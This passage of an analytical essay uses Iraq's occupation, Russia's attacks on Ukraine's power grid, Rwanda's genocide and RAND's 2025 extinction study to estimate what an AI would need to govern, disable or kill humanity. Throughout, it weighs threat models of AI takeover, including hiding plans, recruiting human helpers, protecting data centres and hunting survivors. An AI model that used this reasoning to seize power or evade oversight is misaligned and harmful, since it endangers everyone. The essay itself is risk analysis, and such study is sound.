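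The occupiers recruited Iraqi forces quickly. The National Interest (2003), which described steady progress on security, reported that Iraq had more than 100,000 soldiers, police, border guards and civil defence troops by early November 2003. That number was a poor guide to whether they would fight. In April 2004, one of the first new army battalions refused to go into battle at Fallujah, and many police officers elsewhere deserted or helped the insurgents.

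By late 2006 insurgents, sectarian militias and criminals were killing close to 3,000 civilians a month. President Bush then ordered the surge, which raised the number of American troops from about 131,500 in January 2007 to around 170,000 that autumn. Violence fell steeply over the next year. Many Sunni tribes had meanwhile turned against al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, and American commanders were paying around 100,000 local men, many of them former insurgents, to guard their own neighbourhoods.

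The effects of the reinforcements are difficult to separate from those of the local guards. In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro tried to do so using local records of violence and 70 interviews with coalition officers. They concluded that neither the reinforcements nor the guards would have been enough alone. Sunni fighters had tried to change sides before, and al-Qaeda had killed them for it. In 2007 enough American troops were nearby to protect those who changed sides, and the new guards knew who the remaining insurgents were.

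American troops left Iraq in December 2011. By then the war had killed 4,486 American and 318 allied troops, according to Time. Iraq Body Count, which compiles deaths from press and official reports, recorded more than 110,000 civilians killed. A household survey published in 2013 estimated a total of around half a million deaths, including those from the breakdown of health care and other services. The American government had spent about $800 billion on the war. In 2014 a few thousand Islamic State fighters captured Mosul, one of the country's largest cities, as Iraqi army units many times their size fled.

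### Where the figure of 20 per thousand comes from

Many analysts had predicted that the occupation force would be too small, usually based on the ratio of troops to inhabitants. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the American military, gathered figures from earlier operations to restore order. He argued that the force required depends mainly on the number of inhabitants and hardly at all on the number of guerrillas, because an army that wants to cut guerrillas off from food, recruits and information has to protect or control everyone who might supply them. He later wrote that the purpose is "not to destroy an enemy" but to make residents secure enough to go about their lives (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Force Size and Stability Operations*, 2006).

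At 20 security personnel per thousand inhabitants, a country of 25 million needs 500,000. In the autumn of 2003 Iraq had about 150,000 foreign troops, or 6 per thousand. Adding the Iraqi recruits reported that November raises the ratio to 10. The table compares these figures with five of Quinlivan's cases.

| Operation | Security personnel | Inhabitants | Per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
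| Northern Ireland, from 1969 | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 7 |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 6 |
| Cambodia, 1992–93 | 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2 |
| Iraq, late 2003, foreign troops only | 150,000 | 25 million | 6 |
| Iraq, late 2003, with Iraqi forces | 250,000 | 25 million | 10 |

In the summer of 2003, Dobbins, Quinlivan and colleagues warned in *RAND Review* that the United States had yet to send as many troops to Iraq as past operations had required. James Dobbins, a former ambassador who had worked on several of those operations, said in an interview for *Occupation* that 500,000 troops would be ideal, but he thought 250,000 to 350,000 was more realistic.

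The United States could not have kept half a million soldiers in Iraq for long, because soldiers have to be rotated home. If a fraction *f* of an army is away at any moment and each tour lasts *t* months, a soldier gets *t*(1 − *f*)/*f* months between tours. With a fifth of the army away on six-month tours, that is two years. With a third away, it is one year, which leaves little time to train for anything else. Quinlivan calculated that maintaining more than 10 soldiers per thousand residents in one city of a million people could take a quarter of the American army's regular infantry battalions. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the United States could sustain between 67,000 and 106,000 troops in Iraq, according to a repost of The Atlantic Monthly's *Primary Sources* (2003). The army kept more there by calling up reservists and, in 2007, extending tours to 15 months.

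### Is there really a threshold?

Quinlivan called his cases suggestive rather than definitive, and warned that having enough troops did not guarantee success. He did not test whether operations with 20 per thousand succeeded more often than others. His figure for Malaya includes local police, but his figure for Cambodia leaves out about 60,000 Cambodian police whom the UN was supervising, who would have raised the ratio to nearly 9 per thousand. The ratio for Iraq also depends on whom one counts. It reached about 20 per thousand at the height of the surge only if one includes every Iraqi soldier and police officer, however poorly trained.

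Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) tested the rule on a much larger set of 171 campaigns since the First World War. He found that governments and occupiers with more troops relative to the population tended to do better, but found no support for 20 per thousand, or any other fixed number, as the point at which success becomes likely. Other analysts fitted a curve to past campaigns and estimated a 50% chance of success at 16 troops per thousand people and a 75% chance at 40. On that curve, 20 per thousand gives only slightly better than even odds. All such findings are hard to interpret because governments send the most troops to the places that are hardest to control, which could make extra troops look less useful than they are.

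What the population wants probably matters more than any of this. From late 1945 the Americans planned to police their zone of Germany with one constable for every 450 civilians, or 2.2 per thousand, and Quinlivan judged the force entirely adequate for its limited aims. British India managed with even fewer per thousand, with few foreigners and a great deal of local help. StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* (2003) reports that peacekeepers in African countries have often succeeded with five or fewer per thousand, and attributes the difference to the quality of the troops and the strength of the opposition.

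Germany is a less encouraging example than the ratio suggests. The United States had about 1.6 million soldiers there when the war ended, and the constables took over only after total defeat had left very few Germans willing to keep fighting. An occupier's methods also affect how many troops it needs. According to *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*, foreign forces that try to win people over have needed a lower density of troops than those that rely on coercion.

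### The same sum for the whole world

At Quinlivan's ratio of 20 per thousand, governing the world's 8.2 billion or so people against their will would take about 164 million security personnel. That is roughly eight times the number on active duty in all the world's armed forces, which is around 20 million. The ratio also includes police, of whom there may be another 25 million or so. Soldiers and police together come to between 5 and 6 per thousand, which is enough for most governments because most of their people obey them anyway. The coalition had a similar ratio in Iraq.

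The number of personnel needed depends heavily on the ratio chosen. At occupied Germany's 2.2 per thousand residents, the world would need only 18 million, slightly fewer than are already in uniform. At 40 per thousand, it would need 328 million. Friedman's results give no reason to prefer any one of these figures, so the calculation is more useful for showing the scale of the problem than for setting a minimum for an AI. An AI that people accepted could probably govern with existing police. One that had just fought its way to power against every government would face a situation much closer to Iraq, at least until resistance came to seem hopeless.

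A machine force would not need home leave, so Quinlivan's calculation about rotating tours would not apply to it, although it would still need repairs and fuel. Cheap machine surveillance might also replace many of the people on checkpoints and patrols. Karnofsky's several hundred million copies of an AI system would outnumber the 164 million guards, but a copy running in a data centre cannot search a house. To govern people who refused to cooperate, an AI would need either more robots than anyone has yet built or human recruits, who could desert as the Iraqi recruits did.

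### What the two aims cost

Disabling Iraq took less manpower and money than governing it, though the difference is smaller than one might expect. The 1991 war took perhaps 300,000 person-years of American military service and containment another 240,000 (20,000 people for twelve years), while the occupation took about a million. The difference in money was larger. The 1991 war cost about $100 billion at 2011 prices. The no-fly patrols added relatively little, but high estimates, which count most of the American presence in the Gulf as containment, come to more than $10 billion a year. On these figures, the occupation cost between three and seven times as much as the war and containment combined.

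These totals understate how much harder governing was, because the United States never did it at full strength. Keeping half a million security personnel in place for the whole occupation would have taken more than four million person-years, although many of the personnel could have been Iraqis. The invasion was also easier because twelve years of sanctions had weakened the Iraqi army. On the other hand, the 1991 coalition sent far more troops than the occupation ever had. It sent them to retake Kuwait, which bombing alone had not achieved.

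The extra money spent on occupation allowed the United States to choose Iraq's government, write its early laws and search its weapons sites, none of which it could do during containment. An attacker that doesn't want those powers can avoid most of the expense by not occupying the country. Civilians might still die, as they did from disease in Iraq after 1991.

### Disabling every state at once

The coalition had advantages in 1991 that an AI fighting the whole world would lack. It had secure bases next to Iraq and months to build up forces there. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no major ally willing to fight. The coalition's power stations and factories were also out of Iraq's reach, whereas an AI's computers might be in the countries it was attacking. GAO's auditors thought the war's conditions were so unusual that they limited what anyone could learn from it, even about other wars between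 states.

Containment would also change if an AI had attacked every state. Sanctions on Iraq worked while other countries stopped goods from reaching it, and weakened when those countries lost interest. The AI would have no other countries to enforce sanctions for it, but its victims would also lose their foreign suppliers. Iraq rebuilt partly with smuggled parts and oil revenue, and a country whose trading partners were all in ruins could get much less of either. It is hard to tell which effect would matter more.

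An AI would also have to meet a higher standard than the coalition did. The coalition could tolerate an Iraqi army strong enough to massacre rebels, as long as it stayed inside Iraq. That army would still be dangerous to an AI with data centres in the same country, and so might a much smaller group that knew where the data centres were. The AI would have to prevent people from organising a serious attack anywhere, perhaps for decades, which starts to resemble the control it had hoped to avoid.

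An AI that tried only to disable humanity would also have to know whether it had succeeded. In Iraq, 1,200 experts protected by an army took more than a year to establish that the country had disarmed. Iraq had about 0.3 per cent of today's world population, so the same effort per inhabitant would require nearly 400,000 experts worldwide. Better sensors and faster analysis might greatly reduce that number, but states that had lost their weapons would still have Saddam's reason to bluff, especially if they feared one another. If doubt remained, the AI could attack again whenever it saw something suspicious. It could also send ground forces to check, as the United States did, but it would then have to run an occupation.

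## Ukraine's power grid since 2022: attacks on a society that keeps repairing itself

Ukraine has had far more help restoring its electricity than Iraq had after 1991, when sanctions kept Iraq from buying much of what it needed. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and has bombed its power system since that autumn, while other countries have sent equipment, money and electricity. By December 2026 most Ukrainian regions had daily power cuts, but the grid still worked and the army was still fighting.

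### What Ukraine lost and restored

The campaign began on 10 October 2022, when Russia fired 84 cruise missiles and 24 drones at cities across Ukraine, according to *Four Years of Energy Warfare*, an overview by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Ukrainians had their first long power cuts that winter. The attacks of spring 2024 did more lasting harm because they wrecked power stations. By February 2026 Russia had carried out 5,796 strikes on the energy system, according to a count by the research project Green Deal Ukraina, cited in UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*.

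The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, tracks how much generating capacity Ukraine has left. *Ukraine's Energy Security* (IEA, 2025) counts "dispatchable" plants, which operators can turn up when people need more power, unlike wind and solar farms. A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Date | Capacity available | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
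| Before the invasion | 38 GW | IEA |
| After the first year of war | 19 GW | IEA |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 GW | IEA |
| Before winter 2024–25 | 15 GW | IEA |
| Before winter 2025–26 (forecast) | 17.6 GW | Energy ministry, via IEA |
| Lowest point of winter 2025–26 | 10.5–12 GW | Green Deal Ukraina, via UA.News |

The estimates do not all cover exactly the same plants, so small differences between them mean little. Bombing caused only part of the early loss, because Russian troops also captured the 6 GW Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022.

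Demand on the coldest evenings reaches about 18 GW, so at the lowest point Ukraine's own plants could supply only about three-fifths of it. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, calls that winter the hardest of the war. Some power cuts lasted more than 24 hours. In Kyiv, breakdowns lasting several days repeatedly left about 6,000 of 11,000 apartment blocks without heat, affecting around two million people. Many flats cooled to 12°C. On 31 January, power failures spread through seven regions and into Moldova.

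A UN commission of inquiry took evidence from 255 people who had lived through these conditions while outdoor temperatures fell as low as −21°C. Elderly people stayed in unheated flats during air raids because they feared getting stuck in a lift on the way to the shelter. In October 2026, the commission concluded that Russia was following a state policy of depriving civilians of electricity and making them suffer, and that this was a crime against humanity (Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure amount to crimes against humanity*). Russia maintains that it strikes only military sites and infrastructure that supports them. Its UN mission said the findings rested on "falsified data" (Hindustan Times' *UN probe says Russia committed war crimes by targeting Ukraine energy sites*).

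The grid recovered faster than its condition in January suggested it would. From mid-March, households had some days without restrictions. The government aimed to restore 6.2 GW of damaged generation before the next heating season, according to Delo.ua's *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону*. Економічна правда's *Шмигаль звітував у Раді про підготовку України до зими* reported that crews had repaired 4.8 GW by the summer. In September Ukraine exported six times as much electricity as it imported.

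Russia stepped up its attacks again that month. By the end of October it had carried out more than 350 and damaged over 800 pieces of equipment, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia has damaged more than 800 Ukrainian energy assets since September*. The energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, told parliament that Ukraine had lost about 350 of them outright (LB.ua's *Шмигаль* (2026)). In November DTEK, the largest private energy company, reconnected nearly eight million households in Kyiv and four regions, according to UA.News' *DTEK Explains the Increase in Power Outages in Kyiv*. That total presumably counts many homes several times.

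DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank, expects electricity shortages this winter even without serious new damage to power stations. In that case, with moderate weather, supply would fall short for about 290 hours between November and March. With heavier attacks, it would fall short for 2,464 hours, or about two-thirds of the time (UA.News, *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter*). The shortfall would then peak at 5.67 GW, and a long cold spell could add another gigawatt (Interfax-Ukraine, *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*). These forecasts leave out damage to substations, which can black out a city even when the country has enough power.

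Businesses have kept operating, but the money they spend on generators and fuel cannot go into new production. Unreliable electricity hurts steelmakers, engineering firms and food producers most. In a survey published in October 2026, 62 per cent of companies named electricity as one of the main risks to their work that winter, and 74 per cent were making backup power a priority. The Ukrainian government, the World Bank and others estimate that rebuilding the energy system will cost nearly $91 billion over ten years.

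### A race between damage and repair

A country's capacity at the end of a month is what it had at the start, minus what it lost, plus what it repaired. Capacity falls only when losses exceed repairs. The numbers in this table are made up for illustration. The imaginary country starts with 20 GW.

| Month | Lost | Repaired | Capacity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 GW | 1 GW | 17 GW |
| 2 | 4 GW | 1 GW | 14 GW |
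| 3 | 2 GW | 2 GW | 14 GW |
| 4 | 1 GW | 3 GW | 16 GW |

The attacker has knocked out 11 GW of capacity in four months, more than half of what the country started with, but repairs kept the total from falling below 14 GW. In the third month, the attacks only offset the repairs, leaving capacity unchanged.

Cumulative totals for Ukraine can mislead in the same way. If Ukraine began the last winter with 17.6 GW of generating capacity and lost 9 GW, it should have had 8.6 GW left, but the lowest estimate is 10.5 GW. Repairs during the winter probably explain part of the difference. Shmyhal has also said that Russia has destroyed or damaged more than 80 per cent of Ukraine's capacity since 2022 (bne IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*). He used a higher pre-war figure than the IEA's, and his total presumably includes plants that crews have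 since repaired.

A slightly more realistic model makes total disablement look harder. As capacity falls, the attacker has less left to hit and the crews have more to repair. Suppose the attacker knocks out a fraction *a* of the working capacity every month and the crews restore a fraction *r* of the broken capacity. The working share then settles at *r*/(*a* + *r*). If both rates are 20 per cent, half the system works. Doubling the damage rate to 40 per cent reduces the working share only to a third, and doubling the rate again reduces the share to a fifth. These numbers are invented too, and real grids behave less smoothly because one failure can set off others. But the formula also implies that halving the repair rate does the defender as much harm as doubling the damage rate.

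Repair in Ukraine depends heavily on people and spare parts. Green Deal Ukraina's interviewees thought critical facilities lacked 25 to 30 per cent of the staff they needed. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Fix it, get hit again* that air-raid alerts force crews to leave the site mid-job, and that Shmyhal accuses Russia of striking the crews themselves. Ukraine has received more than 33,000 tonnes of energy equipment through its foreign partners, according to UNIAN's *Зима близько*. In the same report, Shmyhal says individual repairs are now quick but there are a great many of them, and an independent energy expert warns that spares are running short.

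To reduce the damage, Ukraine has also built extra physical protection around 235 transformers. Shmyhal says that without it, repairs would take months. Ukraine is also adding small power plants because, as the IEA points out, many small plants are harder and more expensive to attack than a few large ones. Milder weather helps by cutting demand, so the same damaged grid that fails in January may have power to sell in September.

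### Does hardship make people give in?

People often conflate two claims about attacks like these: that the hardship coerces people into giving in, and that the damage leaves them physically unable to resist.

The political scientist Robert Pape examined the first claim in *Bombing to Win* (1996), using more than thirty air campaigns from the First World War to the Gulf War. He found that *punishment*, making civilians suffer until their government yields, hardly ever worked with conventional weapons. Campaigns that succeeded did so by *denial*, convincing a government that its military strategy would fail. Pape argued that Japan surrendered in 1945 because its leaders had lost hope of defending the home islands, and that the burning of its cities had little to do with it.

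Pape argues that states will accept very heavy losses to keep territory they regard as their own, and that conventional bombing seldom does enough harm to make them give it up. Governments can also limit the harm by moving people and rationing supplies. Civilians under attack tend to blame the attacker, and those who despair are usually too busy finding food and shelter to overthrow their government. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons because they can do far more harm.

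Three years after the book appeared, NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days, blacking out much of the country, and its leader, Slobodan Milošević, withdrew his forces from Kosovo. Stephen Hosmer of RAND argued in *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (2001) that punishment played a large part in his decision, because damage to power stations, bridges and factories had made Serbs desperate for the war to end and Milošević expected much worse if he refused. Pape's defenders can reply that Russia had stopped backing Serbia and that NATO had begun to discuss a ground invasion, either of which might have persuaded Milošević that he would lose anyway. Hosmer's case is still a serious one, and it suggests that hardship can help to coerce a leader who has somewhere to retreat to and expects to survive the settlement.

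Ukraine so far fits Pape better, because its government has not accepted Russia's terms after four years of attacks on the grid. But public support for fighting on has fallen. Gallup found that 73 per cent of Ukrainians wanted to fight until victory in 2022 and 24 per cent in July 2025, when 69 per cent wanted a negotiated end as soon as possible. That is still far from a willingness to surrender. Power cuts may have contributed to the shift, but so may casualties, lost ground and doubts about American support.

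Whether Pape is right would matter much more to an AI that wanted to govern people than to one that only wanted to disable them.

### Fighting on without reliable power

Ukraine's experience also counts against the second claim. The army, railways and farms run mostly on diesel. Russia disabled the country's last working refinery and kept destroying fuel depots, but traders found other suppliers, and imports of petrol and diesel rose by 8.3 per cent in 2025 to 8.2 million tonnes. Some of that fuel now runs generators that replace the lost electricity.

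Fighting continues during the power cuts. On 26 October 2026, after strikes had caused new outages in six regions, Ukraine's general staff counted 185 clashes along the front (Fakti.bg's *UN*). Ukraine has also been hitting Russian oil refineries. IEA head Fatih Birol linked those attacks to the risk of a diesel shortage in Europe and said that about a third of Russian supplies had stopped (UA.News' *IEA chief Fatih Birol warns of low gas reserves in the EU*).

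The attacks have still weakened Ukraine. Factories without power make fewer weapons, and money spent on transformers cannot be used to pay soldiers. These losses would hurt much more if Ukraine had to supply its army alone.

John Warden, an American air force officer who helped to plan the bombing of Iraq in 1991, replied to Pape in 1997. He thought that Pape paid too much attention to persuading governments. In Warden's view, an attacker who hit enough of a country's essential systems at nearly the same time could paralyse it, and its leaders' wishes would then hardly matter. Such an attack would in effect succeed before repairs could begin. Russia has not come close to doing this, so its campaign is weak evidence against Warden. Iraq is a better test because the coalition did wreck most of its power supply within weeks. Even so, Saddam's army crushed a rebellion that same spring.

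### What would change in a worldwide attack

Ukraine depends heavily on outside help. Last winter, imports covered about a fifth of its electricity consumption. In February, nearly half of those imports came from Hungary, which threatened to cut them off during a dispute over Russian oil. Foreign governments and banks pay for much of the repair work. Almost all of Ukraine's fuel comes from abroad, as do its only interceptors that can stop Russian ballistic missiles. Even this help is not always enough. According to РБК-Украина's *МЭА рекомендует Украине установить прайс-кэпы на определенном уровне*, the lines from Europe can carry at most 2.45 GW to Ukraine and Moldova together. That is less than half of the shortfall in DiXi's scenario of heavier attacks.

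Humanity as a whole has no outside supplier. If an AI damaged every industrial country at once, each would need its transformers and engineers at home. Large transformers take a long time to make even in peacetime, and the factories that make them need electricity, so repairs could slow as grids lost capacity. This hasn't happened in Ukraine because the factories that supply it are out of Russia's reach. Diesel would not keep armies running indefinitely, since refineries and pipelines also need power. IEA members undertake to hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of their net imports, which would give them months, but not years, to repair their grids.

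However, an AI would have much more to attack. Russia, with the resources of a large state, has concentrated on one country for four years. The world has well over a hundred times as much dispatchable capacity as Ukraine had in 2022, spread over many separate grids with different equipment and owners. Many hospitals, farms and army bases also have their own generators. An AI would have to outpace repairs almost everywhere, because a large industrial country that kept its power could start supplying other countries.

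Cyberattacks may be easier to scale than physical attacks because software is easy to copy. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. A much more capable attacker might do lasting damage, but it would still have to deal with differences between grids and with people who could work around the computers.

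An AI would also need electricity to run. Russia can black out Kharkiv without cutting power to Moscow, but data centres mostly draw their power from the same grids as the cities around them. An AI that shut down those grids would shut down its own computers once the backup fuel ran out. If it spared the grids it used, people living nearby would still have electricity, which they could use to organise, and they would know which lines to cut. It could build separate power stations in advance and defend them, but it would still depend on human workers for as long as people ran the industry that supplied the stations' fuel and spare parts.

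## RAND's 2025 study of what human extinction would take

The bombing of Iraq and Ukraine left the great majority of people in both countries alive. In May 2025 RAND, the institute where Quinlivan worked out his force ratios, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI could kill everyone. The lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, wrote it with Lathrop and Moon, an engineer and a mathematician. He summarised it for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio, cites the study.

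The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer admits that he and his colleagues started out as sceptics. They asked only whether an AI could wipe out humanity, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction, however many people died.

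One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would not confirm it, because the three researchers might have overlooked one. "Conclusively" is also a demanding standard, since an attack could have a good chance of working and still not meet it.

The researchers examined how an AI might exploit three dangers often called existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change). They did not estimate a probability. Forecasters had often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent, but the team doubted that such numbers helped policymakers.

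### Nuclear war, disease and climate change

Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The fires would also put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Some climate modellers have estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, which would leave about three billion alive. Others expect much less smoke and a milder effect. The full report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), concludes that there was "no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons under existing constraints.

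Disease worried the researchers more. Past plagues have killed enormous numbers of people without permanently ending any large society, but the researchers thought an engineered pandemic could plausibly threaten extinction. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, so an AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them another way. In the report itself, the researchers wrote that they could not determine whether extinction by disease was likely and could not rule it out.

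Vermeer thinks ordinary global warming would not be enough to cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make other gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. The report calls this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of its hypothesis. An AI would have to organise the manufacture of these gases on a huge scale and hide it from international monitors, and the report leaves it unclear how AI would be instrumental in doing so.

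Disease and climate change would therefore fail for different reasons. A pandemic could spread before governments had time to respond, but it would miss isolated people. Extreme heating would affect everyone, but slowly enough for people to find the factories and shut them down. RAND's researchers also recognised that an attacker might combine several threats, in which case no single one would have to kill everybody. It is therefore risky to conclude that extinction is out of reach because each threat falls short on its own.

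### The four requirements

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI's attempt at extinction would fail unless it met four requirements:

1. It would have to aim at extinction.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing until it was too late to stop.
4. It would have to keep going without people to maintain it.

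Only eliminating humanity would require an AI to meet all four conditions. It would not have to meet the last one if it governed people, or if it disabled them but spared the workers who ran its power stations.

RAND's requirement that the AI aim for extinction is the most open to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an AI could cause a catastrophe without intending to harm people. Their argument covers the collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, so it does not contradict RAND directly. But an AI that already ran the world's industry might make the environment uninhabitable for its own purposes, without wanting people dead. RAND's requirement is more convincing for an AI that still has to act in secret, because people would stop an accident on that scale if they could.

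The list may also make extinction look less likely than it is. Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of acquiring each of the last three abilities. If the chances were independent, it would get all three less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But an AI good enough at engineering and planning to run factories without people would probably also be good at hiding its plans. If the three abilities always arrived together, the chance would be 20 per cent. The RAND team did not multiply probabilities this way, and Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to. He notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have seen that it can deceive.

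### Counting the survivors

Much of the case that extinction would be hard to cause rests on simple arithmetic. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The table shows how many people would survive at other death rates, for a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Share killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
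| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. An attack that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave 820,000 people, and it would have to kill 99.99995 per cent to leave only 4,100.

A few thousand survivors is a rough figure, and whether that would be enough depends on where they were. If one person in ten thousand survived, spread evenly across the world, a city of a million would have 100 people left and most villages would have none. Many survivors might never meet anyone else, let alone grow enough food. But if all 820,000 survivors lived on a few remote islands that the attack had missed, they would number about twice the population of Iceland and still have their farms, families and boats.

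Remote people also limit how much an attacker can gain by making an attack deadlier. If an attack misses a share *u* of a population *N* and kills a share *k* of the people it reaches, *N* × [*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *k*)] people survive. For example, if an attack on 8.2 billion people misses one in a thousand and kills 99.99 per cent of the rest, about 9 million survive, including the 8.2 million it missed. Those 8.2 million would survive even if *k* were 100 per cent.

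### From collapse to extinction

Most governments and armies would have stopped working long before the death toll reached 99.99 per cent. If 90 per cent of people died, the 820 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century. Most of the specialists who keep modern industry and weapons working would be dead. An AI whose only goal was to make people unable to stop it would probably have succeeded by then, and might have done so with far fewer deaths.

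Even losses on this scale do not guarantee that resistance will end. In the century or so after 1492, disease, war and forced labour killed around nine in ten of the indigenous people of the Americas. Europeans conquered most of the survivors, but the Mapuche in what is now southern Chile stayed independent until the 1880s. However, the Mapuche could fight with horses and lances, while an AI's surviving opponents would need something that could damage a defended data centre.

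Public discussion often fails to distinguish collapse from extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that when people give odds of "doom", some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Elon Musk has put the odds at around 20 per cent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the odds of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent. Neither number can be read as a forecast of extinction alone. Hinton, who estimates 10 to 20 per cent, calls all such figures wild guesses.

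Sienicki and Sienicki argue that worldwide disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation, and that collapse does not imply extinction. Some people depend much less than others on power grids and supermarkets, and survivors can adapt. Anyone who claims that an AI could kill everyone has to explain how it would reach every survivor.

The survivors would also be unusually hard to kill, because they would include people who lived in remote places, people who had prepared, and people who had seen what was happening and fled. If 820,000 people were spread evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, each would have about 165 square kilometres. In reality they would live in groups, which would be easier to spot from the air but better able to look after themselves.

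An AI would have to hunt for these people after the society that built its equipment had fallen apart. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the AI would have to manage without people because causing full extinction would take further action even after society had begun to collapse. Human crews would no longer be repairing its aircraft or supplying its fuel, so an AI that relied on them would lose the means to search at about the time it needed to search.

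An AI that could maintain itself could go on searching for survivors for decades, since they would be unable to rebuild quickly. Like the weapons inspectors in Iraq, it would have trouble proving that there was nothing left to find. But it might not have to find everyone. RAND's study warned that a small population could be viable and still die out, because it would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. People too scattered to have children would also leave no successors, though the last of them might live for another seventy or eighty years.

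### Rwanda in 1994

In past genocides, the killers have usually been governments or had governments behind them, and they have relied on large numbers of people to take part. Eliminating a population may therefore be no easier than ruling it, even though it doesn't require collecting taxes or keeping schools open.

Between April and July 1994, Rwanda's government organised the killing of the country's Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 civilians died. Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in attacks, or 14 to 17 per cent of active adult men from the Hutu majority. He interviewed 210 prisoners who had confessed and been sentenced, and asked how many people had been in their group. The groups averaged 22 people from each *cellule*, the smallest unit of local government. He multiplied that average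 by the number of cellules where genocide had occurred, then adjusted the total for soldiers, for people who joined on different days and for places with fewer attacks.

*Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023) reached a similar figure from different evidence, by matching records from about 1.6 million trials in local courts. It estimated that the courts had found 229,000 to 234,000 people guilty of violent offences. Some other estimates are more than twice as high.

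Many of these people did not kill anyone themselves. Straus thought that a small number of armed or especially zealous participants probably did most of the killing. In his illustration, 20,000 people, a tenth of the total, were responsible for three-quarters of the deaths. Human Rights Watch cautioned that the number of killers can't simply be calculated from the number of victims, because a soldier with a machine gun might kill dozens of people while a whole group with clubs killed one. Rwanda's figures therefore can't usefully be scaled up to the population of the world.

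In some ways the genocide took less effort than an occupation. Even if 200,000 people had taken part every day for 100 days, their effort would total about 55,000 person-years, compared with roughly a million for the American occupation of Iraq. But there were 25 to 30 participants for every thousand of Rwanda's roughly seven million inhabitants, more than the 20 per thousand that Quinlivan suggested for keeping order. The victims were also a minority, and the government already ruled the country.

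That existing rule mattered a great deal. Later scholars showed that officials had planned the violence, with lists of people to kill, trained militias, radio propaganda and a dense network of local administrators, although some early commentators had described it as a spontaneous outbreak in a collapsing state. Most of the large massacres took place at churches, schools and government buildings where people had gathered. Attackers also searched houses, fields, woods and marshes, and the organisers had the help of neighbours who knew who the victims were and where they lived, but some Tutsi survived in hiding until rebels defeated the government in July.

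An AI with enough machines could do without human participants, much as Forethought's imagined dictators could do without human soldiers. It would then have to build, power and repair the machines, and find people without their neighbours' help. The Rwandan genocide is not evidence of how hard that would be. But its organisers used the government throughout, which weakens the idea that an attacker who wants people dead can skip governing.

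### Threats that nobody has thought of

About a month after the RAND study appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). The Observatory objected that the researchers had given no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear war, disease and climate change, and argued that they had in effect tried to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves. It called the study's main conclusion "vastly overconfident".

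The objection is sound, because three known threats are a small sample of what a much more capable AI might devise. A team in 1925 would not have included nuclear weapons. Ruling out one route tells us little about routes nobody has described. But Vermeer's public conclusion was milder than the Observatory's criticism suggests. He wrote that killing everyone would be very hard but not completely out of the question, and that it was not absurd to say AI could do it.

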